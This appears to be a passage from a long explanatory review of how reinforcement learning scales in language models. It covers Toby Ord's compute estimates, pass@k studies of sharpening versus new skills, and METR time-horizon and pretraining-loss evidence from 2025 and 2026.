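Toby Ord is pessimistic for a different reason. A developer can use extra compute to train a model for longer, or to run the finished model for longer on each question, which researchers call scaling inference. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the two using OpenAI's published charts.

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed two graphs of scores on the AIME, a mathematics competition. With about a hundred times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20 to 80 percent. With about a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute, it rose from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half as many points. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute instead of two, or 10,000 times more instead of 100. In general, if a gain takes x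 times more inference compute, it takes about x² times more reinforcement learning compute.

Ord checked the estimate against a chart from the launch of o3 in April 2025. Across the training of o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 26 to 88 percent, which fits the estimate. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 also needed a third as many tokens to reach the same score, which fits because 3 squared is about 10. GPT-5, from August 2025, needed a third as many tokens as o3 on a software test and a science test. This check is weaker because Ord does not have OpenAI's figure and assumes that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

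The figures for inference have wider support than those for training, which come from one company and mostly from one competition. Ord found the same climb from 20 to 80 percent in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. All of this evidence dates from 2024 and 2025.

Ord estimates that the compute used for reinforcement learning would have to grow by a factor of a million to give a boost like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The estimate assumes that each new GPT generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute, that matching this boost through inference takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, and that reinforcement learning compute must grow by the square of that factor. This is the paper's most striking number but also its least certain, because the 1,000 figure relies on two older estimates, one of them from a 2021 study of board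 games, and squaring it magnifies any error. If 100 times more inference compute were enough, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow by a factor of 10,000.

### What the exchange rate leaves out

The main objection to Ord's calculation is that it compares the two kinds of compute only where both are still helping. Extra thinking eventually stops improving a model's answers, and reinforcement learning raises the score at which this happens. Suppose a model levels off at 50 percent however long it thinks, and further training raises that limit to 80. No amount of inference would have taken the original model to 70 percent, so Ord's comparison doesn't apply at that score. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had probably had at least 10,000 times more reinforcement learning than its earliest trained versions. Taken literally, Ord's rule implies that one of those early versions could match it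 by thinking a hundred times longer, which is hard to believe.

Ord accepts part of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did only slightly better than its predecessor when both wrote answers of the same length, but training had taught it to make good use of about 30 times more tokens, and most of the improvement came from using them. Ord points out that a company pays for training once but pays for longer thinking every time somebody uses the model. He is right about the cost, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning contributes little, because the longer thinking was useless, or nearly so, before the training.

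Ord links the poor scaling to the shortage of information in outcome rewards, but a constant shortage can't explain it. If every lesson always takes 10,000 times more compute than in pretraining, the whole curve moves to the right on a logarithmic scale and its slope doesn't change. The slope gets shallower only if something gets worse as training goes on.

Longer attempts may explain the shallow slope. During R1-Zero's training, attempts grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. That alone would halve the slope. Allowing for such effects, one critic guessed that reinforcement learning would need between 1,000 and 10,000 times more compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is still a poor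 rate but far less than a million times more.

Developers might also be able to improve the slope. Meta penalized Muse Spark for long thinking during training. On some tests, including the AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again as its solutions lengthened. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems with less thinking, as well as to think for longer. Ord's slopes also come from a period when developers were increasing compute much faster than they were adding new problems and practice environments. More varied tasks might improve the returns, but OpenAI's charts don't show whether they would.

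### How much of the compute it already takes

Despite these objections, the amount of computing power that reinforcement learning needs is still a problem. Its use of compute could grow so fast in 2024 and 2025 because it started from almost nothing. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, only 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute. In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis still described the laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

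Some developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. A later DeepSeek model had a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of its pretraining cost. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the coding model had 20 times more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, on the same base model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. Scores on Cursor's own coding test kept improving, with the largest gains on hard tasks. For Composer 2.5, a 2026 model built on the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Cursor puts "additional training and RL" at 85 percent of total compute. That figure is an upper limit for reinforcement learning, since the additional training may include more text prediction.

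The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning determines how much the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds to the total. If reinforcement learning uses r times as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Example | Total compute after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
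| 1% | Ord's illustration for o1 | 1.09 times as much |
| 3.75% | R1-Zero | 1.3 times |
| 10% | Later DeepSeek model (all post-training) | 1.8 times |
| 100% | Grok 4 | 5.5 times |
| 570% | Composer 2.5 (upper limit) | 8.7 times |

OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3 therefore added very little to the total cost of training. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached Grok 4's level but were probably close, and he expected "another jump or two" in reasoning before further increases became expensive.

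After that point, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than a company's total training compute for long. By one estimate, the training compute of leading models grows about twelvefold every two years between 2022 and 2026. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 22 months. About seven months passed between the announcement of o1 and the launch of o3, so progress from this source would be about a third as fast as before. The estimate also assumes that investors keep paying for larger data centres.

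Companies have some ways around this. Better training recipes get more from the same compute, as the ScaleRL experiments showed. Companies may also be able to shift compute from other work to final training runs. The research group Epoch AI found that these runs account for only a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest presumably goes to experiments and other development work. A company could run fewer experiments and enlarge its final runs for a while, but it would then find fewer of the improvements that make those runs worthwhile.

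A stronger base model is another way to get more from reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its progress came from post-training and more reinforcement learning alone, before it fixed its problems with pretraining. Cursor had devoted an unusually high share of its compute to reinforcement learning on base models it already had, but it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

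## What does reinforcement learning add to what pretraining already gave?

Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. In some experiments, it also led to solutions the model had almost never produced before, usually on tasks slightly too hard for it. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from such solutions, and much of their evidence comes from a measure called pass@k.

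### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's pass@k score on a test is its average over all the tasks. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the score measures the share of tasks the model can solve given many tries.

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving any given task on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5 percent, but its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, is 96 percent. Another model always solves 60 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it scores 60 percent on both measures. Training that turned the first model into the second would make it twelve times as accurate and far more useful to anyone who needs an answer on the first try, but the model would lose the ability to solve 40 percent of the tasks.

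### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning has roughly this effect. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

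With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number through bad reasoning, so the team read the solutions to the hardest school-arithmetic problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Guessing is even less likely to succeed in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests, and the results there were similar.

On the two problems the team checked, the base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own most typical solutions. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised its scores at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current RLVR can achieve.

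Even if they are right, models could still improve a lot before reaching that limit. For each of the six algorithms the team tried, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

### The case for new skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) reached the opposite conclusion using an artificial task in which a model predicts what a function will do to a string of letters. One function might reverse the string and another might double each letter. Through reinforcement learning, models that already knew the individual functions learned to work out combinations they had not seen. The researchers count this as a new skill because people also build many of their skills from simpler ones.

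*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this view with a small model that rewrites strings of symbols according to fixed rules. Its pretraining data was fully known. After training with only a pass/fail reward, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts helped at first but then stopped helping.

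But models don't automatically combine the skills they learn. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problem-solving, models practised two skills separately and often scored above 69 percent on each, but usually failed on problems that needed both. Their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practising the skills one at a time may not be enough for models to learn to combine them.

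*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before reinforcement learning began. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was given arithmetic puzzles written in an unfamiliar notation. Some puzzles asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. Supervised fine-tuning taught some versions of the model only one of these strategies and others both.

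Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles raised accuracy from 47 to 96 percent in models that could already use both strategies. These models quickly learned which strategy suited which puzzle, then got better at carrying it out. Models that could use only the forward strategy levelled off at about 60 percent. They solved about a tenth of the backward puzzles by working forwards, so they had some successes to learn from, but they never learned the other strategy.

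The team also tested combinations, and the results seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on puzzles with three to five parts helped only if the model had already seen two-part examples. Perhaps three-part puzzles were too hard to start with, so nearly every attempt failed and GRPO had almost no signal to learn from.

### What changes inside a chess player

It is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning has taught an ordinary language model a new skill, because nobody knows everything its pretraining text contained. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Jingyan Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by using chess. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on games people had played online. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing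 a move. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, giving a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. They ran this last stage on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million weights.

They combined the two stages of training in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref)

R is the pass@1 score after reinforcement learning, and C is the compute spent on it. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the pretrained model predicts moves in games it has not seen. f(L) is the score at a fixed reference amount of compute, C_ref, and it rises as the loss falls. g is how many points each tenfold increase in C adds to the score. It depends on the model's number of weights, N, and more strongly on the number of pretraining tokens, T.

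Good pretraining raises the score and makes further reinforcement learning more productive. At the reference amount of compute, ranking the runs by pretraining loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by final score. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens added a little under two percentage points to the gain from each later tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

The formula predicted the scores of runs left out of the fit to within about two percentage points. The error grew to nearly five points when the team left out all the largest model's runs, so the formula is less reliable for models bigger than those it was fitted to. It has no ceiling, but only because most of the runs stopped before their scores levelled off. The 20-million-weight models trained long enough for the team to fit a curve that levels off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 percent and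 were higher for models with better pretraining.

The team then asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between the two stages. A small budget should go almost entirely to pretraining, because a weak model gains little from reinforcement learning. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning in the 20-million-weight model rose from 5 to 32 percent. By the formula, the best share was about 20 percent for a model with 50 million weights and 28 percent for one with 680 million. Somewhat different splits would have scored almost as well.

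These shares are best for pass@1. Pass@16 rose in the smallest model, but in the larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining was often the better way to raise it.

To see why, the team looked at the probabilities that a 50-million-weight model gave to individual moves. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model's preferences, each new probability would be the old one raised to some power α above 1, then rescaled so that the total is 1:

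p_new ∝ p_old^α

After 750 training steps, the best single value of α, 1.35, accounted for only 17 percent of the change. Fitting a separate α to each position accounted for about half of the change in a typical position.

On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured while the correct move stayed outside the top three. A wrong move never earns a reward in its own puzzle, so it presumably becomes more probable because similar moves succeeded in other puzzles. Pass@16 barely changes because the model becomes more likely to solve some puzzles and less likely to solve others.

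A 5 percent threshold for a "discovery" is fairly generous, because a move with a probability of 4 percent would turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. But a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would take about 16,000 attempts to solve. If training makes each of the three moves likely, the model can suddenly solve a puzzle that was practically impossible before, even though every move was already available. This difference between single steps and whole solutions may explain much of the dispute.

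The team checked part of the result outside chess by pretraining a language model with about 1 billion weights, mostly on mathematical text. They applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 14 versions of it, saved at points from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens into pretraining. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted better scores after reinforcement learning, and more pretraining made the scores rise faster. The team measured only pass@1, so this experiment doesn't show whether the flat pass@16 or the changes to individual moves carry over to mathematics.

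### Tasks just out of reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) tested directly when reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model. (Yang Yue, who led the work on sharpening, is a different researcher.) They pretrained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

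Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems of the lengths used in pretraining. But when the models practised on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and also on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Practising on much too easy or much too hard problems did not bring this improvement.

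Simple arithmetic suggests how practice on easier problems can bring harder ones within reach. Suppose a model gets each step right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will solve a 12-step problem about once in 70 attempts and a 20-step problem about once in 1,250. If practice on 12-step problems raises its accuracy to 95 percent per step, it will solve 20-step problems 36 percent of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it now solves 20-step problems often enough to practise on them next.

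Reinforcement learning still needed some relevant examples in the pretraining data. In another experiment, the team varied the share of pretraining problems that used a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. These problems had only two operations. Reinforcement learning failed in the new setting when they made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data or less, but when they made up 1 percent, the models learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations there.

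The team also tried mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model learns by predicting the next token in examples close to the tasks it will practise later. For the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning worked better than reinforcement learning alone. Spending most of the compute on mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems of 11 to 14 operations, but spending most of it on reinforcement learning worked better on the hardest problems.

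Zhang and colleagues think their results explain why Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sharpened existing skills, while Yuan and colleagues found that it taught new ones. The first study tested models on ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, and the second used a task that pretraining hardly covers.

Outside help can also let a model solve more problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of half a percentage point across five models. They then trained the models in three rounds, each starting with a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. Some of that gain came from the teacher, so the result is weaker evidence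 of what reinforcement learning can do alone.

### Why the same training can widen or narrow a model's reach

Familiarity is only part of the explanation. Cheng and colleagues gave larger language models, Qwen3 with 14 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 12 billion, up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had described, with higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024. But training on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent on BoxNet, a planning task that it had rarely solved. In a set of programming contests, Qwen's pass@1024 rose or fell depending on whether its training included programming problems along with the mathematics.

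The team compared the strategies Qwen used on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 responses per question from each version. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from all 16 of the base model's responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search method.

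That is weaker evidence of discovery than it seems, because if the base model used a strategy 2 percent of the time, there would be a 72 percent chance that none of 16 responses used it.

Cheng and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which reinforcement learning creates no new strategies. Training makes a strategy more likely if it works on the training problems, and the AI then favors it on similar problems too. The AI does better on those where the strategy works and worse on those that need a different one. This fits the chess results, in which some wrong moves became more likely.

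Under this model, pass@1024 can rise even if training discovers no new strategies. If a valid strategy appears once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,024 attempts is about 10 percent. If training makes the strategy ten times as common, that chance rises to 64 percent. The team proved that coverage can also fall when training suppresses strategies that other problems need.

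The study also makes a matched comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which DeepSeek's results lacked. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger Qwen model made Gemma worse on every type of task outside mathematics. Qwen also forgot a good deal, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. On one difficult science test, it beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning generally caused less forgetting but did not prevent it. After Qwen and Gemma were trained on the same mathematics problems, one improved and the other got worse on many other tasks.

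### What small models cannot settle

No practical number of attempts can prove that a base model lacks a solution. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and a solution that appears once in a million attempts will almost certainly not appear in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed eventually. For a company that has to pay for the attempts, whether training makes a solution common enough to use matters more than whether the base model could ever have produced it.

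The controlled experiments also leave out much of what makes language models complicated. The chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and a program can check every move they make. Their task doesn't require facts about the world or fluent sentences. Shen and colleagues therefore warn against using their percentages to decide how much of a language model's budget should go to reinforcement learning.

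The 1 percent threshold is just as hard to apply to larger pretraining runs. In a run of 10 billion tokens, 1 percent is 100 million tokens, which is less than 0.001 percent of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3. If a model needs a fixed number of tokens on a subject, a large model will have been trained on enough to learn the basics of nearly every subject, and reinforcement learning will have a lot to build on, but if it needs a fixed share, most specialised subjects will fall short. Zhang and colleagues varied the share but not the total, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

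There is little evidence from the largest models. Meta reported that while training Muse Spark, pass@16 rose along with pass@1, unlike in the larger chess models. That might mean bigger models or more varied tasks lead to more discovery. But in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base models usually needed tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake the trained ones, so a rise at 16 attempts doesn't rule out a loss at 256.

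## What have the strongest models achieved since 2025, and how much of it is due to reinforcement learning?

Karpathy's July 2025 prediction that reinforcement learning would keep yielding gains has held up. Models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, and in the autumn of 2026 they settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Reinforcement learning's share of this progress depends on the period. From 2023 to 2025 OpenAI's pretrained models hardly got better at predicting text, so most of its progress must have come from later stages of training. In 2026 progress in pretraining sped up too, and the causes of the gains became much harder to separate.

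### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work and averages their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. In symbols, the curve is

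P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, and h is the model's time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the task. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A model with a two-hour horizon has about even odds on two-hour tasks on average, but its odds can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks in that set that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

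In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than five hours that November. The next version, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, but METR's test was running out of hard tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated how long the others would take.

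Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 over 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The choice of tasks could account for the difference between 3.6 and 4.2 months. When METR enlarged its earlier set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Either doubling time is much shorter than the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

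Progress has also been faster than sceptics expected. In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that growth had already passed its midpoint. The horizon has since risen from about five hours to as many as 27. Optimists also found the year hard to predict. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March she thought this much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure is close to her January forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

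METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score most of them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works best under these conditions, so the time horizon measures progress where the method should help most. Performance drops substantially when METR grades the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

### Three proofs

Mathematics has the same advantage. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude, guiding the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the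 next day.

According to Anthropic, humans helped less with a result in theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. Many researchers had assumed that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's AI independently refuted the same assumption.

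OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

These accounts describe how much people steered the models and how someone checked the results, but not how the models became so capable. A proof checker can give reinforcement learning the reliable pass or fail it needs for any number of attempts. But OpenAI also ties its breakthroughs in mathematics to a better pretrained model. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarises the company's account, groundbreaking results began with a model whose "log-perplexity" was about 0.76.

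### Pretraining sped up too

Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then average the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A lower loss L is better, and e^−L gives the probability the model typically assigned to the right token. OpenAI measures this loss on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, or 40 percent. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent.

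Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. He argues from them that the intelligence of these systems comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the other methods are mostly ways of "harnessing" it. If he is right, reinforcement learning matters much less than Karpathy thought in 2025.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models by date and fitted two straight lines. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. At the earlier rate, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years.

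The slow period makes a strong case for the later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4's loss after almost three years. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a reply to Pachocki in December. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes, so two models can have the same loss and very different abilities. The Japanese summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these examples from the reply, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

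| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points with almost no difference in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gap to reinforcement learning. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, GPT-4o had a time horizon of about five minutes and o3 of about two hours, more than twenty times as long. Comparing the two is probably the closest thing to a controlled experiment on leading models, but o3 also thinks for much longer before it answers, so the comparison shows the combined effect of reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

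GPT-4.5 suggests that better pretraining can raise scores substantially. It scored ten points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall in loss from about 0.90 to 0.76 would add about 50 points, more than twice the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Two models are far too few to establish a rate, and GPT-4.5 may have differed from GPT-4o in other ways, but a drop in loss that large could easily explain much of the progress in 2026.

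Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a broader estimate, based on 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equally good pretraining, as measured by loss, scores rose 6.9 points per year of release date. The best open models' scores rose 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress came from something other than lower loss, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. That share includes every improvement after pretraining, from reinforcement learning to longer thinking. It leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning ones, because all 19 were reasoning models. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' models.

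Toby Ord suspects that the measurement exaggerates the acceleration, because recent models train on more code and OpenAI tests them on code. Ivanov got much the same result for the open models on web text, which counts somewhat against this explanation. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models, but not the change of pace in 2026.

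A more serious doubt is whether the acceleration will last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that when OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, it benefited all at once from two years of delayed research and a surplus of computing power. If so, 2026 was a year of catching up, and the loss should soon fall more slowly. Karpathy had expected further S-curves after reinforcement learning. The first clear one in the public data came from pretraining, the oldest stage of training, although companies may be using undisclosed reflective methods.

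### Other possible causes

One obvious possible explanation for the progress is that models use more computing power when they run. A company can test this by running one model with several thinking budgets. A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests that readers of published results can look at costs. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold a year. If the cost of running a model on tasks at its horizon grows more slowly than that, the model's cost per hour of equivalent human work is falling, and heavier spending cannot be the main explanation. If the cost grows faster, part of the progress may come from increases in compute that developers cannot sustain.

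Better tools can help too. A model works inside a program, often called a harness, that lets it run code, read files and see the results. METR partially tested how much this matters by running five models on the same tasks with two of its own test systems. The estimates changed by about a third at most, some up and some down. That is small next to the twentyfold gap between GPT-4o and o3, but the comparison is weak evidence about the much more elaborate harnesses that companies now sell.

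Teams of agents are harder to assess. METR chooses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces, so teams probably contributed little to the time horizons it reports. Teams could matter more in mathematics, where many agents can try different approaches at once. A fair test would give a team and a single agent the same total compute.

Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared, when companies were also increasing inference compute and reinforcement learning. The exception was an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained models for such conditions. But if tools and extra attempts caused the speed-up elsewhere, we would also expect WeirdML's trend to stay steady.

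AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR studied this at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra's summary of the assessment in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

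In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025, so it may have had the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If the pace rises again, that would help to decide between the two explanations, but a steady pace would fit both. By Cotra's reasoning, easy improvements run out sooner at the doubled rate, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to sustain it.

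The causes also affect each other. If agents trained with reinforcement learning help to improve pretraining, some of the improvement in the loss curve is due to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also improve pretraining data, since companies can use reasoning models to write or select training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and settings made it 3.7 times as efficient.

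A company could test how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute by putting several generations of pretrained models through the same course of reinforcement learning, as Shen and colleagues did with small language models, and by putting one pretrained model through several different courses. If it published the scores, with thinking time and tools held equal, outsiders could compare the two stages directly.

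### From mathematics to research

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

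The strength of that reason depends on whether AI research is enough like mathematics. Much of AI research is easy to score, since a new training method either lowers the loss or doesn't. Choosing a promising direction is harder to score, and it can take months to find out whether the choice was right. METR's November tests included some hard-to-score tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

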